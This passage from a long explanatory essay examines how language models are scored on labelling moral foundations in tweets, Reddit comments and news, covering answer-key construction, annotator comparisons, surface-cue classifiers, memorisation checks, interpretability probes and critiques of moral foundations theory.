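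These figures show how the finished answer key works, but not how the language model would have scored against a key built without its answers. The error rates come from a calculation that included those answers. If they help to shape the key, the language model will seem to make fewer errors, so its answers will count for more and the key will move even closer to them. This effect could be weak or strong, and measuring it would require fitting the statistical model to the human labels alone and scoring the language model afterwards.

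The formula gives people and the language model the same advantage, because the labels from both help to write the key. But a news reader labelled only a few articles, each for one assigned foundation, while the language model labelled everything. The language model is therefore the only labeller that connects all the passages, and the hidden category that the method calls "authority" could easily shift towards how the language model uses that label.

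So few labels also leave the error rates undetermined. Two labellers who answer yes or no to the same texts produce four possible pairs of answers, and the shares of these pairs give three independent numbers. The Dawid-Skene model has five unknowns (π and two error rates for each labeller), so many different sets of error rates would fit equally well. In some of them the person is careless and the machine is accurate, and in others it is the reverse. Passages with more labels can help to narrow down these sets, and the choice among those that remain depends on the prior assumptions.

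### Who the models were ranked against

The abstract of the August study cites nearly 700 annotators, which makes a place in the top quarter sound impressive, but about 650 of them worked on the news corpus. The percentile ranks for tweets are based on 23 people and those for Reddit comments on six. The news corpus has many more people to compare the models with, but it has very few labels per passage, fewer than the other two corpora have per text.

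The students who labelled tweets also followed a coding guide that urged restraint, while the models' prompt did not. If a student sees care and a hint of sanctity in a post but marks only care, as instructed, the statistical model may count this as a missed case of sanctity. Some of the cases that the August study treats as students failing to notice a moral foundation are therefore probably cases where they noticed it but followed the guide.

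Marking more freely can't explain everything. For authority, DeepSeek-V3 had a false positive rate only three percentage points higher than the average person's, yet it missed about a third as many positives. If it had only been marking more freely, its false positive rate should have been much higher than people's. The remaining explanations are that the model is more consistent than the average annotator, or that it benefits from having helped to write the answer key.

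### What the researchers say in reply

Skorski and Landowska's main argument for the new method is that simple counting rules hide disagreement. In a key made by either the inclusive or the majority rule, a text that only just qualified gets the same label as one that everyone marked. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to their own July study, which counted every lone mark in full.

They also had experts check posts that the models and annotators had labeled differently. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from outside the calculation. It is most convincing if the experts don't know which label came from the machine. The check can't reveal mistakes that annotators and models share, because it covers only posts where they disagreed, and shared mistakes are what the Dawid-Skene model handles worst.

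Another defence is that false negatives matter more than false positives, which are at worst oversensitivity. An article from Kozminski University compares a language model to a strict security guard at a concert, who annoys people with extra checks but rarely lets the wrong person in. According to the article, the average annotator misses the moral content in more than half of the texts that have it, and models miss it two to four times less often.

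This makes some sense for content moderation, where a person reviews whatever the system marks, but much less for the research these labels were created for. If loyalty is present in 4% of Reddit comments, a labeller with Claude Sonnet 4's August error rates would be wrong on 85% of the comments it marked for loyalty. A psychologist who used it to measure how often people appeal to loyalty would get a figure more than five times too high.

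When the pair ran additional experiments through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, it rejected about 10% of the Twitter data because of abusive or sexual language. A filter this strict might cause trouble even for a moderator, because a system that rejects the most abusive posts can't label them. Error rates calculated on the remaining posts don't include that failure.

Skorski and Landowska softened one claim between the August preprint and the version published in November. The preprint says that models typically rank among the top 25% of human annotators and perform "much better than average balanced accuracy". The published version says that models generally rank in the top 25% "in terms of balanced accuracy". The new wording is more accurate, because models might rank differently on another measure. A labeller that misses 8.7% of the loyalty comments and wrongly marks 19.5% of the others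 has a balanced accuracy of about 86%, even though most of its loyalty marks are wrong. Both versions make the same claim about far fewer false negatives.

Kozminski University also says in its article that being more sensitive to moral signals does not give a model a conscience or values in any human sense. The pair are developing a commercial-style auditing platform called Moralytics, which would tell banks, universities and social media companies how often their models miss harm or injustice. Its users would need to know which rule had produced the answer key, since the figure for sanctity in these two studies was either 70% or 8%.

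### Scoring a model without letting it into the key

A fairer comparison would score each labeller, human or machine, against an answer key that excludes its own labels. *Underperformance or Pluralism* (Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi, 2025) proposes a measure that does this, to help interpret GPT-4's F1 of 0.55 on Reddit comments whose annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.36. F1 and kappa are on different scales, so comparing the two numbers could not show whether 0.55 was good.

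Their method scores one annotator at a time against the average of the others. If one of the two other people marked a text, the target for that text is 0.5, and an annotator who marks it earns half a point. Precision is the annotator's total points divided by the number of texts they marked, and recall is the same total divided by the sum of the targets. F1 combines the two as usual, and a final step corrects for chance in the same way as kappa:

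F1-kappa = (F1 − expected F1) / (1 − expected F1)

To score a language model, the researchers repeat the calculation with its labels in place of the annotator's. They still leave out one person each time, so that the model's targets are made from the same number of people as the annotators' targets. In the invented case of 100 texts, if the three people mark about equally often, the average person's F1 is 0.53 before the chance correction and the model's is 0.67. The model does better mainly because 29% of the average person's marks are on texts that nobody else marked, which earn no points, while only 3 of the model's 25 marks are on texts that no person marked.

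Bulla and colleagues found that modern language models match human performance on real moral labels. This result is more modest than ranking in the top quarter of annotators, but much better than missing most sanctity and loyalty comments. The models also had no influence on the targets in this comparison.

The same precaution would work with the Dawid-Skene model. Researchers could fit it to the human labels alone, then refit it without each annotator's labels before scoring that annotator. In the Reddit corpus, where at least three students labelled each comment, every comment would still have labels from at least two people. In the news corpus, leaving out one reader would often leave a passage with no labels, so those passages could not be used for a ranking without new annotations.

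## Can a model score well from surface cues alone?

A model can match the annotators' labels by understanding the text or by relying on words that often appear with those labels. In the post about the council, "filthy" might be enough for a model to assign the sanctity label, and "kids" the care label. If both methods produce the same labels, researchers can't tell which one the model used by checking its labels against an answer key, however fairly they built the key.

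### How far word lists get

Hoover and colleagues tested a crude cue-based method on the Twitter corpus. They counted the words in each tweet that appear in the original Moral Foundations Dictionary and trained a simple classifier to turn the counts into labels. They repeated this with an updated dictionary and also trained a neural network that reads a tweet's words in order. The table gives F1 against the majority vote. The first column of scores is an estimate, based on the corpus's label counts, of the F1 a program would get by applying a given label to every tweet.

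| Task | Label every tweet | Original dictionary | Updated dictionary | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or nonmoral | about 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Care | about 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Fairness | about 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Loyalty | about 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Authority | about 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Sanctity | about 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The dictionary's 0.61 for telling moral tweets from the rest is lower than a program would score by calling every tweet moral, since about half of them are moral by majority vote. Its scores on single foundations are lower, but much better than a program would get by assigning the foundation to every tweet. On loyalty and authority, the dictionary comes within 0.05 of the neural network.

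Words outside the dictionary also carry a lot of information. In *MoralStrength*, Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri (2019) gave a simple classifier all the words in the Hurricane Sandy tweets but not their order. Its average F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.58 for counts from the original dictionary. They balanced the classes first, so guessing would score about 0.50 and these figures aren't comparable with the table. The classifier got most of the labels right even though, without word order, it can't tell "The police protected the protesters" from "The protesters protected the police".

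However, the Twitter coding guide told annotators to label tweets mainly by explicit signals in the text, so a model that relies on explicit moral words is partly using the criteria annotators were given and isn't always taking a shortcut.

### Moral content in plain words

Suppose the post had instead read, "The council had the lab results in June. Our kids drank from those taps until September." The complaint is the same, but without "filthy", no word sounds especially moral. The program that picked most of the tweets by their similarity to moral words would probably have skipped this version. If many such posts never entered the corpus, a model that can't recognise them loses few points. They may be common elsewhere, since Trager and colleagues note in *MFTCXplain* that explicitly moral language is not common in everyday interactions.

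The same selection also makes the test harder for keyword matching, because it brought in thousands of tweets that sound moral but that annotators labeled nonmoral. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Researchers could find out using the Reddit corpus, where about half of the comments came from outside the top 5% for moral vocabulary. They could recompute the vocabulary scores and check whether a model misses more of the moral comments in that half.

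### Moving a classifier to another corpus

A classifier that had learned what the foundations mean should still work on another website. Trager and colleagues trained BERT on each of the two student-labelled corpora and tested it on both. These are the F1 scores:

| Foundation | Twitter to Twitter | Twitter to Reddit | Reddit to Reddit | Reddit to Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
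| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.58 equality, 0.37 proportionality | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sanctity | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Part of the drop from the first column to the second comes from Reddit being harder to classify, rather than from a failure to transfer. On care, the Twitter-trained classifier scores 0.32 lower on Reddit than on Twitter, and even a classifier trained on Reddit scores 0.13 below that Twitter score. On authority, Reddit's difficulty could account for 0.25 of the 0.34 drop.

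The fairness score falls the most, but the Reddit corpus also splits fairness into two labels, equality and proportionality. Trager and colleagues used the Twitter classifier's fairness answer for both. If they then scored each label separately, a comment about equal treatment that the classifier correctly marked as fairness would also count as a false positive for proportionality. The corpus's label counts suggest that even a perfect fairness detector could not have scored much above 0.67 under that method. A score of 0.34 is still poor, but it should not be compared with 0.82.

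Topics, dates and annotators also differ between the corpora. *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023) also points to differences in annotation instructions and in how finely the labels divide the foundations. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from cues that work on only one site. When the Reddit-trained classifier marked a tweet as fairness, it was right 76% of the time, but it found only 23% of the fairness tweets. This could be because people on Twitter often express fairness in words or hashtags that are rare on Reddit, or because the classifier's cutoff was too strict for tweets.

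Training choices matter too. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025), classifiers trained on Twitter found only 1% to 2% of the authority comments on Reddit. Trager and colleagues trained a classifier that found 44%. They gave rare labels extra weight, which encourages a classifier to use them and may explain part of the gap.

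### Which words does a classifier rely on?

Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, looked for the cues directly. They trained a BERT classifier for each of the seven Twitter topics and measured each word's effect with SHAP, which removes words from a tweet in different combinations and records how the probability of a label changes. They then added up each word's effects over all the tweets on a topic to get its overall impact for that topic. They named the method Tomea.

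The table shows some of the impacts, in standard deviations above the average word.

| Word | Label | Impact in one topic | Impact in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality | fairness | 21.9 (All Lives Matter) | 27.7 (Black Lives Matter) |
| fraudulent | cheating | 22.6 (All Lives Matter) | 16.0 (Black Lives Matter) |
| treason | betrayal | 2.6 (All Lives Matter) | 24.6 (Black Lives Matter) |
| brotherhood | sanctity | 26.9 (All Lives Matter) | 8.3 (Black Lives Matter) |
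| embarrassing | degradation | −0.1 (Hurricane Sandy) | 27.2 (Baltimore protests) |

"Equality" and "fraudulent" are sensible cues on both topics. "Brotherhood" is a strange cue for sanctity, since it sounds much more like loyalty. Some of these differences may come from very few tweets, because only 28 Baltimore tweets count as degradation by majority vote, and only 40 All Lives Matter tweets count as betrayal.

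Liscio and colleagues also combined the differences in word impact into a distance between each pair of topics. Classifiers did worse on more distant topics, with a rank correlation of −0.79. But each classifier had trained on the other six topics before specialising in its own, so the test topics weren't new to it. The correlation may partly reflect how much a classifier loses from its earlier training when it specialises.

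A large impact also doesn't prove that the classifier relies on a word regardless of context. If someone deleted "equality" from a tweet about equal rights, a careful human reader might change their label too. To show that, researchers would need to test the classifier on tweets that contain the word but don't express the moral concern.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

Prompted models don't train on a corpus during the test, but their earlier training data may have included it. Anyone can download the Reddit corpus, with its texts and labels together, from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. To collect the Twitter corpus, Araque and colleagues had to fetch the tweets by ID number, and they recovered only 82% of them, partly because users had deleted tweets. A model's training data could therefore include only the labels or only the tweets.

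How much prior exposure matters depends on what the model saw in training. Seeing a comment among billions of other texts probably helps little with labelling it. Seeing the coding guide is more like studying for an exam. The score would be meaningless as a test of reading only if the model had memorised the labels.

The published precautions do not rule out that models saw the labels in training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* gave models the text of Reddit comments without the labels, which prevents leaks during the experiment but not before it. *MoVa* mentions exposure only as a possible reason why definitions helped on a less widely used dataset. Prompted models rarely average an F1 above 0.6 on these corpora, and small ones often score far lower. This is some evidence against memorisation, since a model that remembered the labels should do much better. If a newer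 model scored 0.9, researchers would need to check whether it had memorised the data. They could give it the first half of each comment and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They could also test it on comments written after its training ended and labelled by trained annotators.

### What happens when the wording changes?

A prompted model cannot learn during the test that "embarrassing" goes with the degradation label in tweets from Baltimore. If it still recognises the foundations, it must be using something more general, though that could still be a sense of which words sound moral.

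Two results in *MoVa* suggest that prompted models don't depend much on particular words. Adding word lists to the prompt didn't significantly improve their performance. They also reached 91% accuracy on social norms that other researchers had reworded while keeping the same values, ahead of two models fine-tuned on the original wording. However, the rewording may not have removed the moral vocabulary. On a third set, from outside the fine-tuned models' training domain, the best accuracy was only 60%.

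Nguyen and colleagues report that Mformer, a fine-tuned classifier, does well on four outside datasets without further training, while Fu and Rizoiu write that such classifiers generalise poorly. The disagreement depends partly on which measure is used. On debate arguments, Mformer's AUC was 0.85 for loyalty and 0.83 for sanctity, slightly better than the prompted model's. But its average F1 on those arguments was only 0.51, so the cutoff is probably part of the problem here too.

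### Looking inside the models

If a model has an internal representation of care that affects its answers, it is probably doing more than matching a list of words. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports a search for such representations in 14 models. For each foundation, the researchers worked as follows:

1. They gave the model about 200 short scenarios that violate the foundation, and recorded its internal activity at the last word of each as a long list of numbers.
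2. They averaged these lists and subtracted the average for other scenarios, such as breaches of social norms. The result is a direction, v.
3. They recorded the model's activity, h, for each Reddit comment and calculated v · h, which measures how far the activity lies along that direction.
4. They checked whether comments that people had labelled with the foundation scored higher than comparison comments.

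The seven models without instruction training scored only slightly above the 0.50 AUC that guessing gives, with medians from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. The test was also fairly easy, because it used only comments with a single label and high annotator confidence, and the reported results came from the layer of each model where the separation was largest.

The interventions had clearer effects. When the researchers added a foundation's direction to a model's activity, the model endorsed that foundation more strongly on a moral questionnaire, and when they subtracted it, the model endorsed the foundation less. Endorsement changed almost linearly with the amount added or subtracted in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. So the directions influence what the models say about morality. But agreeing with a questionnaire item is a different task from labelling a comment, and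 the experiment didn't test whether the same intervention would change a model's labels.

The researchers ruled out length and a simple shared difference in positive or negative tone as explanations for the directions, but vocabulary is harder to rule out. They also split the directions into narrower features and had GPT-5.1 describe what each one responds to, with human checks. Two of these features look more like topics than moral concerns. One, filed under authority, responds to mentions of assistants and assistant job titles, and the other, filed under fairness, responds to discussions of the quality of medical evidence.

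In a newer experiment, described in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) found 91 features in a small Llama model that seemed to separate moral prompts from neutral ones. The features were mostly detecting the word "morally", which ended every moral prompt. When the researchers replaced it with "typically", the features' average activity on the moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007. Ending the neutral prompts in "morally" raised average activity on those prompts from 0.001 to 0.096.

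The same models could still tell kinds of norms apart. After five example sentences, they picked the same standard as human annotators, such as moral, prudential or etiquette, for 81% to 92% of prompts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) similarly reports that the foundations have distinct but overlapping directions inside models. It attributes their arrangement to corpus statistics, so even a real internal distinction may come from which words people use together.

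### Tests that would separate cues from meaning

Better evidence would come from texts in which the words suggest one label and the meaning another. Variations on the post about the council show what such a test could include:

| Change | Example | What a good reader should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase without moral words | "The council had the lab results in June. Our kids drank from those taps until September." | Care is still present |
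| Idiom | "Mum will murder me if I miss the last bus." | No real concern with harm |
| Quotation | "The survey lists 'filthy' among the words residents used for the water." | The writer reports a word without making a moral appeal |
| Irony | "How thoughtful of the council to tell us in September." | The praise is a complaint |
| One changed fact | "The council learned in September that the water had been filthy all summer." | Nobody hid anything, so the case for fairness is much weaker |

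The irony example would work only with separate labels for virtues and vices. A model that took the praise literally might mark care, and one that understood the complaint might mark harm. Most tests of language models merge the two into one foundation, so they would score both answers as correct.

In a related task, models decide whether a passage moralises. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) reports that many models flagged passages containing words such as "duty" or "wrong" even when the writer was only describing or quoting something. Irony and figurative language also caused errors, though less often. People also label such passages differently, so each new test text would need several annotators.

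Liga and colleagues ran a test similar to the last one in the table, using pairs such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Models clearly preferred the better version in 57 to 80 of the 80 moral pairs, depending on the model and the prompt. However, a word list could get that example pair right, because "comforting" and "mocking" are strong cues. A harder pair would change a fact without adding or removing an obviously moral word, as the last row of the table does.

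Researchers should give credit for such a pair only if the model labels both versions correctly. Suppose fairness applies to one version and not to the other. A model that reacts only to the words the two versions share will give the same answer for both. It would get 50% if each text were scored separately, but zero if each pair were scored as one question.

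## Do the foundations describe something real?

A model that labelled every such pair correctly would still be sorting texts into the categories of one psychological theory. If people's moral concerns don't divide into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, a high score might only show that the model has learned to apply the theory's categories.

### Liberals, conservatives and usefulness

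The best-known evidence for the theory comes from American politics. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009), Graham, Haidt and Nosek asked people how relevant each concern was to their judgments, whether they agreed with various moral statements, and how much money they would want for breaking a moral rule. They also counted moral words in sermons from liberal and conservative churches. Liberals relied mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave the five foundations more equal weight. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, report that other teams have replicated the pattern several times, although liberals' lead on care and fairness is slight. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

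A psychologist who asked only about harm and justice would have missed much of this. Graham and colleagues call this kind of usefulness "pragmatic validity", which roughly means that the theory helps to answer existing questions about morality and raises new ones. Scores on its questionnaire also correlate with other measures in expected ways. People who score high on sanctity are more easily disgusted and attend religious services more often, and those who score high on loyalty worry more about national security. The scores help to predict people's positions on culture-war issues even after researchers account for ideology, age, gender and churchgoing.

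Categories can be useful without describing something real, though. Constellations help sailors find north, but the stars in a constellation may be unrelated to each other.

### Do the labels predict anything outside the text?

Mooijman and Hoover (2018), in *Moralization in Social Networks and the Emergence of Violence during Protests*, trained a neural network on 4,800 hand-labelled tweets and ran it on 18 million tweets from the weeks of the 2015 Baltimore protests. Days with violent protests had 1.88 times as many moral tweets as days without protests, while the number on days with peaceful protests was not clearly different.

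People may simply tweet about violence after it happens, so Mooijman and Hoover also compared hourly tweet counts with arrests in Baltimore, which they used as a proxy for violence. When moral tweeting over four hours was one standard deviation higher (on a log scale), expected arrests in the next hour were 1.27 times as high. But arrests also predicted later moral tweets, and only four of the 27 days were violent. They call the results suggestive.

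The study also provides little evidence about the five foundations, because the researchers averaged the tweet counts across them. Their result supports using the labels to tell moral tweets from other tweets, and it could hold even if the theory divided morality badly. In their follow-up experiments, people who saw protesting against the far right as a moral issue found violence at the protests more acceptable, mainly when they heard that most Americans shared their values. These experiments also provide little evidence about the foundations, because the questions were about right and wrong in general and didn't mention any foundation.

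Research on donations has found differences between the foundations. In *Moral framing and charitable donation*, Hoover, Johnson and colleagues (2018) searched tweets about Hurricane Sandy for links between moral values and talk of donating, then tested the patterns in preregistered experiments. Overall, they report consistent associations for care and loyalty, but only the last of the five studies measured real donations. The others measured what people tweeted, what they thought would motivate donors, or what they said they would give.

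In *Moral Framing and Online Fundraising Outcomes*, Kim and Hemphill (2026) found that GoFundMe campaigns that appealed to loyalty received more donations and more engagement from supporters, while campaigns that highlighted harm did not receive larger gifts per donor. These findings concern different outcomes, so they don't show that appealing to loyalty raises more money than highlighting harm. Campaigns that appeal to loyalty may also already have a close community behind them, which would bring in donations whatever the wording.

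The news corpus team's dictionary explained 2.9% of the variation in how often people shared 1,607 news articles on Facebook, compared with 0.8% for the original Moral Foundations Dictionary. Both figures are small, and some of the 2.9% may come from scores for positive and negative tone that the team included. Sanctity was an especially strong predictor, but the words with high sanctity scores were about sexual violence, racism and exploitation, which many readers would connect with care or fairness.

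There is fairly good evidence that moral language is associated with behaviour, but much weaker evidence that dividing it into the five foundations improves predictions of that behaviour.

### Do people's answers fall into five groups?

If loyalty is a distinct concern, people who agree with one statement about loyalty should tend to agree with others about loyalty, more than with statements about care. Factor analysis tests whether answers to a questionnaire cluster in this way. On the theory's original questionnaire, a model with five clusters fits better than a model with one or two, and researchers in several countries have found the same. This is not strong support for five distinct foundations, because the five-cluster model still fell well short of the usual standards of fit in all of these studies, as Atari and colleagues, who include Haidt and Graham, concede.

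The theory allows values to differ between countries, and *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that people in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco value sanctity and loyalty more than people in Western countries do. But if a question measures different things in different countries, researchers can't tell a difference in values from a difference in how people understood the question. Iurino and Saucier (2020) found this problem with a short version of the questionnaire in 27 countries.

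Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) defended the theory in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*. Using data from 30 societies, they found that five clusters fit well in both kinds of culture, and better than two. But the questions did not measure their foundations equally well in both. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the same five clusters may appear in many places without the scores being comparable.

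These faults don't carry over directly to the labelled corpora, because a questionnaire measures what people value and a label records what a text appeals to. Trager and colleagues describe a study by Kennedy and colleagues (2021) that compared people's Facebook posts with their questionnaire scores. People who scored high on care, fairness or sanctity used more words associated with that concern, but it found no such link for authority or loyalty. Annotators could recognise appeals to loyalty even if loyalty were not a separate part of anyone's psychology, just as readers can recognise a detective story without a mental faculty for detective stories.

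Language models' own questionnaire answers only partly match the theory. Moral foundations theorists group care and fairness as concerns that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind groups. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models that scored high on one of the group-binding foundations tended to score high on the other two, as expected. Care scores, however, correlated with sanctity and authority scores but not strongly with fairness scores. The paper attributes this to every developer trying to prevent toxic output. If that is right, the pattern reflects company policy at least as much as the structure of morality.

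### Is it all about harm?

The psychologist Kurt Gray thinks the foundations have a single source. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (2012), Gray, Young and Waytz argued that people judge every wrong by one template, in which someone acts on purpose and someone vulnerable suffers. On this view, a person who condemns the desecration of a grave sees a victim, perhaps the family or the dead person's soul. Gray and Keeney (2015) added that the scenarios researchers had used for sanctity were stranger and less serious than the ones for harm, which alone might explain why people reacted differently to them.

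Haidt and his collaborators reply that sanctity behaves differently from harm in many experiments. They also accuse Gray's side of changing what counts as harm to suit the argument. The second reply seems strong, because a theory that counts damage to a soul as harm can explain almost any judgment after the fact. Brain imaging partly supports both sides. Moral violations of all kinds engage the same general brain systems for thinking about other people, but each foundation also has its own pattern of activity.

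Someone who accepts Gray's view would grade some answers differently from the annotators. Skorski and Landowska give three Reddit comments in which, they write, no annotator detected moral language but Claude Sonnet 4 did. One asks whether France's president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". The model marked care, among other foundations, because the word "dictator" suggests that people need protection. Gray could easily agree that the comment implies a harmed victim, but someone who relied on explicit signals would have good reason to leave care unmarked.

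### Cooperation and liberty

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry agrees that morality has several parts but divides it differently. In his theory, called "morality as cooperation", moral rules solve recurring problems of living together. He identifies seven kinds of solution: helping family, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property.

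Some texts fit Curry's list better than they fit the moral foundations. Another of Skorski and Landowska's three comments urges someone to report the theft of their cat to the police. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled it care, fairness and authority, but the obvious category is respect for property, which is on Curry's list and not in moral foundations theory. Other texts fit Curry's list worse, such as the post about the council that let children drink filthy water. It might count as an appeal to family because it says "our kids", but the list has no separate category for concern about strangers who suffer.

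In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, Malik, Youk and colleagues used crowd-sourced highlights to build a dictionary for Curry's categories. They compared it with earlier dictionaries, including the one from the news corpus, in ten analyses of news, journal entries, presidential speeches, social media and films, and it did better in most of them. Curry helped to build it, but so did Frederic Hopp and René Weber, who had worked on the news corpus dictionary, so the favourable result did not come only from Curry's side.

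The result is awkward for moral foundations theory, because its defenders appeal to its usefulness. But it doesn't show that Curry is right about where morality comes from, because seven categories may do better than five partly by capturing more detail, whatever the categories are.

Liberty is the most familiar candidate for a sixth foundation. Libertarians value it as an end in itself and care less than other people about many of the original concerns. An annotator with only five foundations has no good label for "Nobody has the right to make me close my shop." The annotator might choose fairness, since the writer mentions a right, or subversion, but the writer's main concern is liberty.

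Supporters of the theory answer that they never insisted on a fixed list. This makes the theory easy to repair but also hard to refute, because any concern that doesn't fit can become a new foundation. Graham and colleagues tried to limit this with five criteria. A foundation should be common in people's judgments of others, produce automatic feelings, appear widely across cultures, show signs of being innate, and already have a good evolutionary explanation. An answer key, however, needs a fixed list, so a model that correctly recognises an appeal to liberty gets no credit if the key has only the classic five.

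### Splitting fairness in two

In 2023, Atari and colleagues made the largest official revision to the theory, replacing fairness with equality and proportionality. Critics had complained that the theory ignored people's concern about inequality, and other researchers had shown that beliefs about equal shares and deserved rewards were separable. The team wrote a new questionnaire and tested it in three studies with 3,360, 3,902 and 1,410 people, drawn from 25 populations in all. They concluded that equality and proportionality are distinct foundations but stressed that the two are not opposites, since someone can want hard work to be rewarded and also want less inequality.

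Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality changes how to interpret the older political findings. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that liberals in the new data valued care and equality more. One fairness item on the old questionnaire was whether "some people were treated differently from others", which sounds much more like equality than proportionality. Liberals' higher fairness scores may therefore have depended partly on which kind of fairness the questions were about.

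Testers who merge the two labels again, as Skórski and Landowska did, lose this distinction. The Reddit corpus shows how much can disappear. Trager and colleagues took almost the same number of comments from r/antiwork, a left-leaning forum about work, as from r/Conservative in its US politics set. These are the majority counts:

| Forum | Comments | Equality | Proportionality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
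| r/antiwork | 1,771 | 132 | 202 | 334 |
| r/Conservative | 1,776 | 200 | 84 | 284 |

With a single fairness label, the two forums look fairly similar. With two labels, r/antiwork talks more about what people deserve and r/Conservative talks more about equal treatment, which few people would have guessed. (The labels don't show which side a comment takes, so some of the equality comments on r/Conservative may be complaints about measures meant to promote equality.)

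Merging labels can also turn disagreement into agreement. Suppose one annotator marks a comment as equality, a second marks it as proportionality and a third marks neither. Neither label has a majority, but if researchers merge the two into fairness before they count the votes, fairness has a two-to-one majority.

Merging the labels is still reasonable, because the Twitter and news corpora have only one fairness label and nobody can compare results across all three corpora otherwise. But after merging, we can't tell from the score whether a model understands both ideas or only one.

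### Moral talk that fits no foundation

The Reddit team's label for leftover moral judgments, thin morality, turned out to be the most common moral label in the corpus:

| Label | Comments, by majority vote | Share of all 16,123 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Thin morality | 2,414 | 15.0% |
| Care | 2,032 | 12.6% |
| Equality | 1,325 | 8.2% |
| Authority | 1,047 | 6.5% |
| Proportionality | 983 | 6.1% |
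| Loyalty | 598 | 3.7% |
| Sanctity | 323 | 2.0% |

Thin morality makes up about 28% of the moral labels in this table. That is a large share to fall outside the foundations of a theory meant to cover the main kinds of moral concern.

How much the thin morality comments count against the theory depends on whether they give a reason. According to Trager and colleagues, words such as "right", "wrong", "good" and "bad" usually mark thin morality. Their example is a tweet that calls someone "a good guy" without saying why. Comments like this are no evidence against the theory, because people often make moral judgments without giving their reasons. Curry's seven categories couldn't classify "a good guy" either. But the label also covers comments giving a reason that the theory leaves out, such as liberty or property, and those would count against the theory.

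Some comments with the thin morality label may not be moral at all. On r/nostalgia, a forum for fond memories, 207 of 1,342 comments (15%) have the label, the same share as in the whole corpus, while all the foundation labels add up to only 68. Across the ten larger forums, thin morality varies only from about 11% to 19%, while care varies from under 2% on r/nostalgia to 31% on r/relationship_advice. Thin morality is about as common in talk of childhood memories as in arguments about politics, so the label probably includes some ordinary praise, along the lines of "cartoons were better then".

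A small study could settle much of this. A few trained annotators could sort several hundred of the 2,414 comments into bare verdicts, reasons outside the theory, and judgments that aren't moral. If most were bare verdicts, the result would favor the theory. If many were about liberty or property, the theory would need more foundations.

Tests of AI models mostly hide the issue. Skórski and Landowska counted comments labeled "thin morality" as having no foundation present. That is correct for a question such as "Does this comment express care?", but it would be wrong to conclude that a comment with none of the five foundations has no moral content.

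Their remaining Reddit example probably shows this mistake. The commenter criticises a therapist for breaking a confidence and writes, "It's immoral and extremely disrespectful". Trained students are unlikely to have missed the moral judgment. More likely, they marked it as thin morality, and the label disappeared when the researchers prepared the data. Claude Sonnet 4 marked all five foundations, including sanctity, on the grounds that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. Skorski and Landowska present this as the model detecting what people had missed, but the students may have seen the judgment and decided that it didn't belong to any foundation.

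Models may have difficulty identifying thin morality. Llama-3-8B's F1 on thin morality was 0.23 when Trager and colleagues prompted it about one label at a time, but 0.01 when they prompted it about all the labels together.

The changes to the Reddit labels may also affect the scores of trained classifiers. In their July study, Skórski and Landowska trained and tested a DeBERTa classifier on each corpus separately. These are its AUC scores:

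| | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Any foundation | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Fairness | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Authority | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Care | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Loyalty | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Sanctity | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The classifier did much worse on Reddit than on Twitter for only two labels, fairness and no foundation, and the researchers had altered both in the Reddit data. They had merged two kinds of fairness into one and grouped thin moral judgments with texts that had no foundation. The Twitter annotators had neither a split fairness label nor a thin morality label. This overlap could be a coincidence, since fairness may be easier to spot in tweets full of words like "equality". Training the same classifier on the original Reddit labels, with thin morality counted as moral, would show how much of the gap comes from the relabelling.

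## Whose moral sense do the labels record?

Whether or not the five foundations are real, someone has to decide which of them a text expresses. For the tweets and Reddit comments, that person was usually a left-leaning student at a private university in Los Angeles. If people with other politics or from other countries would have chosen different labels, a model's score partly measures how closely its labels match those students' judgments.

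### Who the annotators were

Hoover and colleagues published a summary of the politics and values of their 13 annotators. Ten were liberal (two very liberal, five liberal and three slightly liberal), one was moderate, and two were conservative (one only slightly). The annotators were looking for appeals to sanctity, among other foundations, but mostly gave it little weight in their own moral judgments. On the moral foundations questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 3.55 for fairness, but only 1.96 for authority, 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for sanctity.

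The researchers expected this skew because of where they recruited. They collected the information after the labelling, so they did not use it to choose the annotators. The summary covers only those 13 people, though Skorski and Landowska count 23 in their data.

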